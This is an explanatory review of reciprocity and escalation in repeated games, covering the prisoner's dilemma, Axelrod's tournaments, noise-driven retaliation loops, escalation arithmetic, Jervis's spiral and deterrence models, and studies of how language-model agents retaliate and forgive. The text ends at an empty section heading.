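# Reciprocity and escalation among language-model agents in repeated interactions

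## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how language models play it

Reciprocity means responding to help with help and to harm with harm. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because companies deploy language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions step by step with the record of earlier steps in its input, and these agents increasingly deal with one another. When two agents meet repeatedly, each can base its behaviour on what the other did last time. This can sustain cooperation, but it can also keep the agents retaliating long after the original harm. Researchers have mostly used theory and simple games to study whether language-model agents get stuck retaliating and what makes them stop.

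Researchers most often use the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it. The game leaves out most of what makes real conflicts complicated, which makes it possible to work out exactly when a player benefits from reciprocating.

### One round, then many

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. These are the usual payoffs, with A's points first and B's second:

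| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs T, R, P and S. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation, 5) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff", 0). Two cooperators each get R (reward, 3), and two defectors each get P (punishment, 1). Defecting earns A 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The repeated game also requires 2R to exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

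Repetition changes the players' incentives because defecting in one round can reduce a player's points in later rounds. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, called the continuation probability. A point that a player would earn n rounds from now is then worth δⁿ points today, and the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The uncertain ending matters because if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperation in the round before then cannot be rewarded in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

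A strategy in this game is a rule that specifies a move after every possible history of play. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. The last two are forms of conditional cooperation, in which a player's cooperation depends on the partner's past moves.

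Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round. Any such rule consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating: after both cooperated, after I cooperated and you defected, after I defected and you cooperated, and after both defected. Tit-for-tat's probabilities are 1, 0, 1, 0. Grim trigger also needs only the previous round, with probabilities 1, 0, 0, 0, because once either player defects, the two never both cooperate again.

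How much future does cooperation need? Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P in every round after that, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly, and this opens up a cleverer way of cheating. The player defects, cooperates during the one round of retaliation, and then defects again on the partner's restored cooperation. The payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). The same alternation follows if two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects a single time, since from then on each copies the other's previous move and they exploit each other by turns. Cooperation does at least as well as the alternation when

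δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit-for-tat must also deter permanent defection, but that requires only that δ be at least 1/2, as already derived. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points, permanent defection 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation 7.8, so grim trigger would keep a self-interested partner cooperating but tit-for-tat would not. At δ = 0.7, the values are 10, 7.3 and 9.8, so both rules would sustain cooperation, though tit-for-tat would do so only narrowly.

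If a tit-for-tat partner defects once and then goes back to copying, the injured player faces the same comparison. At δ = 0.7, retaliating starts the alternation and is worth 9.8, while overlooking the defection restores cooperation and is worth 10. Whenever δ is high enough for tit-for-tat to deter defection, the victim of a single defection loses nothing by overlooking it, and usually gains. But a player whom everyone expects to overlook defections deters nobody, and forgiving rules have to solve this problem. The thresholds also do not guarantee cooperation. Two players who always defect have no reason to change at any δ, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

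### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used computer tournaments to study which rules do well against many unknown partners. For the first, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), he recruited mainly experts in game theory. Fourteen programs played one another, copies of themselves and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. It also won the second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), in which the 62 entrants knew the first results and could design against them.

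Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's win to several properties. It is never the first to defect. It retaliates against defection, so a partner cannot benefit from exploiting it for long, and it is forgiving, cooperating again as soon as the partner does. It does not try to outscore its partner, and in fact it cannot. It is also clear. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that partners can easily identify it and predict what it will do, and that their best response is then to cooperate.

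Tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament holds up, within limits. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Most of the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen that plays much like tit-for-tat but has extra steps for getting out of mutual defection. The average cooperation rate was 75%, partly because many entrants had designed their programs to get on with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues expanded the field to 272 strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest among the original entries, in 16th place. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead when they added noise, a small chance that a move comes out wrong, which can trap two tit-for-tat players in retaliation. The tournaments therefore support reciprocity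 among partners that are mostly inclined to cooperate, but they do not show that tit-for-tat is the best rule in general, although people often cite them as evidence that it is.

### A language model as a player

Researchers run this game with a language model through a small program that prompts the model each round. The prompt in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) is typical. It lists the four outcomes with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, states a 70% chance of at least one more round, and shows both players' moves in the last ten rounds. It also includes an instruction to think step by step about what the opponent is likely to do and what serves the model's own long-run interest. The model writes its reasoning and ends with a line that names its move. The program reads that line, gets the opponent's move, adds the round to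 the history and builds the next prompt. In this set-up, the model has no memory of the game beyond what is in the prompt.

Experiments differ in whether the models know when a match will end and in how unreadable replies are scored. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and other classic rules, with a stated chance that the match would end after each round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) instead tells the models that there will be ten rounds. Game theory predicts defection throughout when the end is known, so the same cooperation rate means something different in the two designs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) responded to an unreadable reply by asking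 the model again up to twice, then recorded a defection if that failed.

Rapoport's program repeats its partner's last move, and nothing else can affect its choice. A language model typically samples its answer from a probability distribution that depends on the entire prompt. It can therefore make different moves after the same history, and a change to the prompt can alter its move even when the game stays the same. For these reasons, a language model playing the game is not a strategy in the theory's sense.

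Such changes can be very large. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds and described the same strategic persona to them in two ways. The copies cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain description and 23.0% with a more descriptive one. Changing how the prompt framed the game moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points, and changing how it presented the history moved it by up to 6. The two persona descriptions shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played itself, but by an average of 27 when it played fixed programs such as tit-for-tat and always defect. Each agent's move goes into the other's next prompt, so a modest difference in inclination can grow over the rounds. The persona description also had a larger effect in self-play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a smaller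 one for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Multiplying every payoff by ten also should not affect play, because both thresholds are ratios of payoff differences and stay the same. Han and colleagues tested five commercial models in 10,000 games at ten scales, from a hundredth of the original payoffs to a thousand times the original. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models.

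A longer history doesn't change how tit-for-tat plays, but it often makes language models less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past rounds included in the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two past rounds and 20.6% with eighty. Across seven models and four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or above regardless of history length.

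Older models provide the best-documented cases of the opposite failure, ignoring something that should matter. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, swapped the payoffs so that "defect" became the cooperative move and "cooperate" the selfish one. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both from 2024, still opened with "cooperate" in every run. They had recognised the game, and their written reasons cited tit-for-tat, the famous advice about it. When Ong removed the game's name and labelled the moves X and Y, the models' choices largely followed the payoffs. Early models also responded little to δ, although the whole case for cooperation depends on it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of δ, and GPT-4 did not respond to it either. This had begun to change by 2025,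 when Payne and Alloui-Cros found that newer models discussed the time horizon in their written reasons and played differently when it changed.

Finally, a model may try to infer which rule its partner follows and choose its moves accordingly. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tracked these guesses sentence by sentence in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter open model from the DeepSeek family, over 250 games against five fixed opponents. Reasoning improved the model's play against four of them but worsened it against tit-for-tat, where the probability of the best move, cooperation, fell from 0.71 before the reasoning to 0.35 after it. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a strategy that always defects.

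The mistake is understandable. Once both sides are defecting, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect all leave the same record, and the only way to identify tit-for-tat is to cooperate and see what happens. The simplest test takes two cooperative moves, because tit-for-tat defects in the first round in response to the player's last defection and cooperates only in the second. At δ = 0.7, the test loses an expected 1.7 points if the partner always defects (1 in the first round and 0.7 × 1 in the second), after which the player can go back to defecting. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the two moves followed by steady cooperation raise the expected total from 3.3 points to 7. Testing therefore gives a higher expected total than defecting throughout if the chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat exceeds about 32%. Results from a single mid-sized model are weak evidence about current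 frontier systems, but any player would face the same ambiguity.

Researchers also have trouble telling which rule a model is following, because several rules often prescribe the same moves over ten rounds. Han and colleagues therefore report only which classic rule a model's play most resembles. "The model plays tit-for-tat" is best read as meaning that its play is closer to tit-for-tat than to the other classic rules.

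### Retaliation loops and escalation

Answering harm with harm can lead to a retaliation loop or to escalation. In a retaliation loop, each side keeps responding to the other's harmful acts with its own, but the harm need not grow. In escalation, each response is more severe than the act that provoked it.

Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can get stuck retaliating against each other, but they can't retaliate more harshly each round, because the game has no move worse than "defect". Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating, and two who both defect get 1. Either loss adds up over a long game but stays the same size each round. The closest a two-move game comes to escalation is punishment that lasts longer each time. Gradual, a classic rule that Payne and Alloui-Cros included, answers a defection with as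 many defections as the partner has committed so far, then cooperates twice to offer peace.

When actions vary in severity, retaliation can grow harsher. Suppose each side answers with k times the harm it has just received. If k is 1, they keep retaliating at the same level. At k = 0.8, the tenth answer does about a tenth of the original harm, and the retaliation dies out. At k = 1.2, the tenth answer is about six times as severe as the first act, although no single step looks like much of an overreaction. Two agents that both mean to answer in exact proportion will still escalate if each overestimates the harm it has suffered by a fifth. An experiment with only two possible moves cannot detect these changes in severity, however many rounds it runs, so evidence on escalation has to come from settings where agents choose how severely to retaliate.

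## How one harmful act turns into lasting retaliation

One mistake is enough for two players to end up retaliating against each other, even if neither is hostile. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can work out exactly what follows from that mistake.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and cooperate for two rounds. In round 3, A means to cooperate, but an error turns the move into a defection.

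| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

From round 4 on, the two swap places every round and average 2.5 points each, until another error occurs.

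The effect of the next error depends on which player makes it. In each round of the alternation, one player intends to cooperate and the other intends to defect. If an error turns the defection into cooperation, both cooperate and the alternation ends. If an error turns the cooperation into defection, both defect, and they keep defecting for 1 point each because each copies the other's last move. One more error then only brings back the alternation. A single error is therefore enough to move a cooperating pair into the alternation, but a pair stuck in mutual defection normally needs two errors to return to cooperation, and the second must be made by the player who intended to defect.

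### Why rarer errors don't solve the problem

To find the long-run result, follow the copies backwards. A's move in round 10 copies B's move in round 9, which copied A's move in round 8, and so on to the start of the game. Call the chance that any one move comes out wrong ε. A's move in round n is cooperation if the chain behind it contains an even number of errors, and the probability of that is

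p = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks towards zero over time, so p approaches one half. B's move in the same round depends on a chain that shares no moves with A's. If errors are independent, the two moves are independent, and the four outcomes become equally likely. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

*Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) also derives that each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, but uses a different method, a matrix of the probabilities of moving from each outcome to the next. The opening moves make no difference in the long run, so two tit-for-tat players who started by defecting would also end up averaging 2.25.

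A smaller error rate only delays this. With errors in 1% of moves, each player can expect 2.38 points in round 100. With errors in 0.1% of moves, the expected score is still 2.90 in round 100 and takes until round 1,000 to fall to 2.38. This is because errors start the loops and only errors end them, so if errors become ten times rarer, loops start a tenth as often but last ten times as long. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) states more generally that players following fixed rules with a small error rate ε take on the order of 1/ε rounds to escape from a loop.

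Errors lower tit-for-tat's average score more in longer games. At δ = 0.7, a match lasts 3.3 rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players with a 1% error rate still get about 2.97 points a round. At δ = 0.99, a match lasts 100 rounds on average, and they get about 2.53. This is a problem for tit-for-tat because players need a long future to make cooperation worthwhile.

The figure of 2.25 also depends on the two players erring independently. If they always erred in the same round, they would switch back and forth between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average only 2.

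### Turn-taking, and partners who don't retaliate

In many exchanges, the two sides take turns. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied this version of the game in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. A mistake between two tit-for-tat players does more immediate damage here than when players move simultaneously. Each move copies the one just before it, so after one player defects by mistake, both keep defecting until the next mistake.

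In one simulation, players could give up 1 point to give their partner 3 in each of 100 rounds, with a 5% error rate. Without errors, two cooperators would have scored 200 each. With errors, two players who always meant to cooperate averaged 190, while two tit-for-tat players averaged 104.5. The errors alone therefore lowered the average score by 10 points, and retaliation accounts for the other 85.5 points that tit-for-tat players lost.

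The loop continues only if both agents retaliate. You et al. show this for the simultaneous game. When tit-for-tat meets a partner that always tries to cooperate, both still cooperate in about 97% of rounds at a 1% error rate. An error by the cooperator spoils two rounds, because tit-for-tat defects in the next one, while an error by tit-for-tat spoils only one, because the cooperator doesn't retaliate. But a partner that never retaliates is also easy to exploit, which is why generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat are designed to forgive only some defections.

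Errors can also undermine reciprocity across a whole population. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) models players who tend to imitate higher-scoring neighbours. When players could use only fixed rules that respond to the partner's last move, such as tit-for-tat, repeating the game strongly favoured cooperation, but any rate of error removed that advantage. The loss is this abrupt only in games that never end, and in shorter games it would be gradual. Fixed rules that also took account of a player's own last move kept some of the advantage while errors were rare. This is consistent with the trace above, where retaliation persists because A takes no account of having defected first.

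### Grim trigger and the cost of a severe threat

Grim trigger turns a single error into permanent defection. If two players both use it and each errs in 1% of moves, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Within two rounds of that error, both have switched to defecting permanently. They then average about 1.03 points a round, slightly more than the 1 point for mutual defection, because errors occasionally make one of them cooperate. These errors don't restore mutual cooperation, since neither player responds to cooperation anymore.

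In Zagorsky and colleagues' simulation, two grim players averaged 28.1 points over the 100 rounds, compared with 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players and 10 for two players who always defected. The grim players therefore lost almost all the benefit of starting out cooperatively.

Grim trigger works at a lower δ than tit-for-tat, so it looks like the better deterrent when there is no noise. With noise, an agent will eventually have to carry out grim trigger's harsher threat, and the threat no longer works once that happens.

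### When the answer can be larger than the harm

When acts vary in severity, the outcome also depends on the response multiplier k, the ratio of each answer to the harm that provoked it. If the first act does 1 unit of harm, the next five answers are:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.74 | 3.84 | 5.38 |

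Suppose each retaliation does k times as much harm as the act it answers. If k is above 1, each act does more harm than the last until one side stops or runs out of worse things to do. If k is below 1, the retaliation dies out, but the total harm can still be several times the original. At k = 0.8, it is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original harm, including the first act.

The two sides can have different multipliers. If A's is 1.4 and B's is 0.8, each full exchange multiplies the harm by 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, so the conflict escalates even though B always responds with less harm than it received. One side can stop the escalation alone by lowering its multiplier enough to bring the product below 1. For B, that means a multiplier below 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

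This is a deliberately crude model. Real agents can change their multiplier halfway through, respond to several past acts at once or simply leave.

### How proportionate answers grow

People can escalate even when they are trying to respond in exact proportion, as a physical experiment shows most clearly. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003), six pairs of volunteers used a device that let each press on the other's left index finger. A motor started each trial by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing for three seconds each, and each was told to apply exactly the force they had just felt. Neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn, and after eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons.

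Scientific American's *Can't Tickle Yourself?* reports that the volunteers did not think they were escalating. They insisted they had followed the rule and suspected that the experimenters had secretly told the other person to double the force.

Shergill and colleagues then tested 12 more people individually. Each felt a force on one finger and tried to reproduce it by pressing on the same finger with the other hand. They consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. The researchers concluded that the brain predicts and discounts the sensations caused by the body's own movements, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

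Six pairs is a tiny sample, but the overshoot itself has replicated well. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) combined new and existing data on people matching forces on their own fingers to test whether the brain subtracts a fixed amount from self-produced force or divides it by some factor. Division fitted the data better. The factor was 1.61 in one study of about 120 people, and in another it ranged from 1.45 for young adults to 1.97 for older ones.

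With a fixed discount, each response would exceed the last by the same amount and harm would grow linearly, whereas a constant factor makes harm compound, as in the model with k. These factors don't directly estimate k, though, because the participants were pressing on themselves rather than responding to a partner.

This mechanism involves the fingertips, which software doesn't have, so it isn't evidence of how a program will behave. But the same arithmetic applies to any agent that consistently gives less weight to the harm it does than to the harm it suffers.

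Whether people see an act as giving or taking can have a similar effect. *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* reports five experiments, led by the psychologist Boaz Keysar, that used a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money. Some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it away. Others started with nothing and took part of their partner's $100. When partners later had a chance to respond, they matched giving with similar giving but responded more selfishly to taking, even when both had left them with the same amount. Keysar told Scientific American that people judged giving $50 to be more generous than taking $30, although the partner ends up with $50 in the first case and $70 in the second.

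*Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity* cites research showing that such responses also depend on social norms, emotions and what people think of the other party. A single value of k is therefore at best an average over many situations.

### Accidents that look deliberate

An accidental defection looks the same in the record as a deliberate one. Suppose nine out of ten partners mean to cooperate but defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, while the tenth defects in half of all rounds. If a new partner defects in the first round, the chance that it is the frequent defector is 0.05/0.059, or about 85%. If well-meaning partners erred 10% of the time, the chance would be only 36%. So the rarer accidents are, the more each one looks like hostility. A long record of cooperation would lower the estimate, because a frequent defector would have defected much earlier, but a new partner has no record.

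If an agent mistakes an accident for a deliberate act and punishes the supposed intent as well as the damage, its response will exceed the original harm. The partner did not cause the harm deliberately, so it interprets the response as an overreaction.

In Zagorsky and colleagues' model, players do not notice their own mistakes. If that is also true of A in the trace above, A believes it cooperated in round 3 and that B defected first, in round 4. B traces the conflict to A's defection in round 3. Each can honestly describe everything it has done since as a response to the other. Comparing accounts would settle the matter only if they could agree on what happened in round 3.

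### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Scholars of international politics have long argued about what to do in this position. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two competing accounts, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises.

In the spiral model, one state punishes another, expecting this to improve the other's behaviour. The punishment instead frightens or angers the other state, which becomes more aggressive. The first state concludes that it was too lenient and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The model's remedy is conciliation.

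The deterrence model starts with a state making a concession in the hope of satisfying its opponent. The opponent instead concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally decides to hold out, the opponent no longer believes its warnings and goes too far. Under this model, the remedy is to stand firm from the start.

adambrown.info's *Jervis: War and Misperception* associates the spiral model with the First World War, in which states exaggerated one another's hostility, and deterrence theory with the Second, in which aggressors underestimated how willing others were to fight.

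The main question is whether harming the other side makes it do more harm next time or less. Both can happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B has just seen A defect. If A plays tit-for-tat and defected by mistake, B should overlook it, because retaliating would start a cycle of defections. If A keeps defecting until someone responds, B should retaliate, because overlooking the defection gives A another 5 points and B another 0. B can't tell from the record which response is right.

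Those involved in a spiral find it hard to recognise. The MIT handout gives a psychological explanation: states underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe the other side forced them into it, and assume the other side knows this. They therefore mistake hostility they provoked for unprovoked malice. A state that makes this mistake will think it is facing the aggressor described by the deterrence model, and will choose the policy that makes a spiral worse.

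Other lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish spirals driven by misperception from "tragic" ones that arise from real competition for security. Better information might end a spiral driven by misperception, but it would help much less where interests conflict.

The handout also suggests that firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor, because that side will read any concession as weakness. Conceding is more dangerous when the other side is strong, when its demands are illegitimate, or when its gains would help it take more later. But the handout advises that conciliation may be safer with aggressors that sincerely believe their claims are legitimate, or that forget each hostile act as soon as they have committed it.

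## Which rules of reciprocity language models follow

Whether two language-model agents get stuck in a retaliation loop depends on how each responds to a defection and how soon it cooperates again. Researchers have measured both since 2023. The results vary widely between models, and sometimes just as widely between two experiments on the same model.

### Early results with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama

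In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, so the models could easily have returned to cooperation. GPT-4 instead defected in every round after the first.

The researchers then tested whether the prompt's wording explained GPT-4's refusal to forgive. They reordered the options, relabelled them with numbers or other letters, and counted the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points, but GPT-4 remained just as unforgiving. When they told it beforehand that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. This was the most profitable response because the partner would never retaliate.

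GPT-4 did start cooperating again in round 3 when the prompt said that the other player can sometimes make mistakes. Tit-for-tat would do the same against this partner, retaliating in round 2 and then copying the partner's return to cooperation. But Akata and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so this result is close to a single observation of a model from 2023.

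Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found different behavior in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and in GPT-3.5. Each model played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, from 0% to 100%, and the researchers repeated each game 100 times. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play, and the models mostly scored between 80% and 100%. All three models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily and seldom retaliated as long as the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

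A random opponent plays the same way whatever the model does, so defecting throughout would have earned the most points, and forgiveness could not have changed the opponent's behaviour. These games therefore measure how much harm a model tolerates, but not whether its tolerance would end a conflict.

Researchers also mean different things by forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues give a model a lower score if it keeps defecting after the opponent has gone back to cooperating, so tit-for-tat counts as fully forgiving. Later studies mostly count how often a model cooperates immediately after the opponent defects, which tit-for-tat never does, so it scores zero.

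### Working out a rule from a record of play

A player that never cooperates again could be following more than one rule. To tell these rules apart, researchers count how often the player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This gives estimates of the four probabilities that define any rule with a one-round memory. Here, a player is "exploited" if it cooperated while its partner defected, and "exploiting" if it defected while its partner cooperated.

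Besides tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the rule that comes up most often is *win-stay-lose-shift*. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves, so its probabilities of cooperating are 1, 0, 0, 1.

Suppose a partner cooperates in eight rounds except for defections in rounds 3 and 6. Each rule then produces the following moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) and counts of cooperation:

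| | Moves in rounds 1–8 | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | C C D C C D C C | | | | |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C C C D C C D C | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | no cases |
| **Grim trigger** | C C C D D D D D | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | C C C D D D C C | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

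All three rules cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after being exploited. They differ only in what they do after defecting. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift make identical moves until round 7, because win-stay-lose-shift keeps defecting while its partner cooperates. Their moves differ only after the partner defects a second time.

Akata and colleagues' program defected only once, so GPT-4's behaviour fits win-stay-lose-shift as well as grim trigger. The two rules would lead to very different outcomes if two copies of the model played each other. If one of two win-stay-lose-shift players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. After the same mistake, two grim trigger players never return to mutual cooperation.

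In the tit-for-tat row, mutual defection never occurred, so the record doesn't show what the player would do after it. Rare outcomes leave gaps like this even in large experiments. Han and colleagues required at least 30 observations of each outcome and had to drop 38 of their 250 combinations of model, language and payoff scale from part of their analysis. The method also assumes that only the last round matters, and an agreement to take turns can look like retaliation.

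### How readily models return to cooperation

Payne and Alloui-Cros estimated these probabilities from seven tournaments and almost 32,000 decisions. In the last tournament, three models played one another, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and a program that moves at random. Every round had a 10% chance of being the last. The models cooperated this often:

| | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected | Rounds to recover |
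|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 3 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 12 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 49 |

The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the average number of rounds two cooperating copies of a model would take to return to mutual cooperation after one defects by mistake. It assumes that both follow the measured probabilities exactly after the mistake. The chance that both cooperate in the next round is 0.626 × 0.647, or about 40%, for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.091 × 0.159, or about 1.4%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matches in this tournament lasted about ten rounds on average, so a pair of Gemini agents would usually not return to mutual cooperation before the match ended.

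All three models almost always cooperated while things were going well. Their overall cooperation rates of 95.8%, 95.7% and 92.5% would not have revealed the results in this column.

These figures come from one tournament and shouldn't be read as fixed rules. In an earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini played mostly against classic programs and cooperated after only 15.5% of the rounds in which it was exploited, compared with 47.3% here. A player that responded only to the previous round would have cooperated at about the same rate in both. GPT-4o mini was probably also responding to earlier moves, which differed because its opponents did. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

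The same problem affects their interpretation of a tournament in which they kept reintroducing the random program. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after 11.0% of the rounds in which it was exploited, up from 3.4%, and they say it had learned to forgive random defections. A different mix of opponents is a simpler explanation, because the prompt showed each model only its current match and gave no information about whether the tournament as a whole had become noisier.

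The expected length of the game affected the two main models in opposite ways. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave even less, and at 75% it cooperated in just 2.2% of rounds. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative at 75%, reaching 95.7%. Higher-scoring agents gained copies between phases of each tournament, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament.

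*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers more recent models, 25 in all. It pools rounds from the prisoner's dilemma and other cooperation games, and reports how often each model cooperated after each kind of move by the partner:

| | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% |
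| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The paper classifies most of the Claude models and GPT-4.1 as strict reciprocators, close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, close to grim trigger. It calls the two small GPT-5 models unconditional defectors. Llama 3.3 70B fits none of these types, because it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation.

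The distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is weaker than it looks. It rests on the Gemini 3 models cooperating after fewer than 3% of defections, but GPT-4.1, which is in a different group from Gemini 3 Pro, has a lower rate than that model. Tit-for-tat would have a rate of zero. Continued defection after the partner has gone back to cooperating would reveal a grudge, but a figure that averages over the model's own last move can't isolate that. The frontier models also played each fixed opponent only once per game.

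A model that cooperates only to avoid retaliation should defect in a round announced as the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to round 9 but in none of them in round 10, the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, while people in similar experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Claude's cooperation may therefore not depend on the threat of retaliation, although according to the paper, the model may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end.

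*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. It also found marked differences in how the models forgave and exploited partners in repeated games. The same instruction to be "rational" shifted the behaviour of different model families in opposite directions. After observing a model in five to ten scenarios, the researchers could predict its behaviour in new ones, but the predictions explained only 51% of the variation on average and 70% at best.

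### Asking about one outcome at a time

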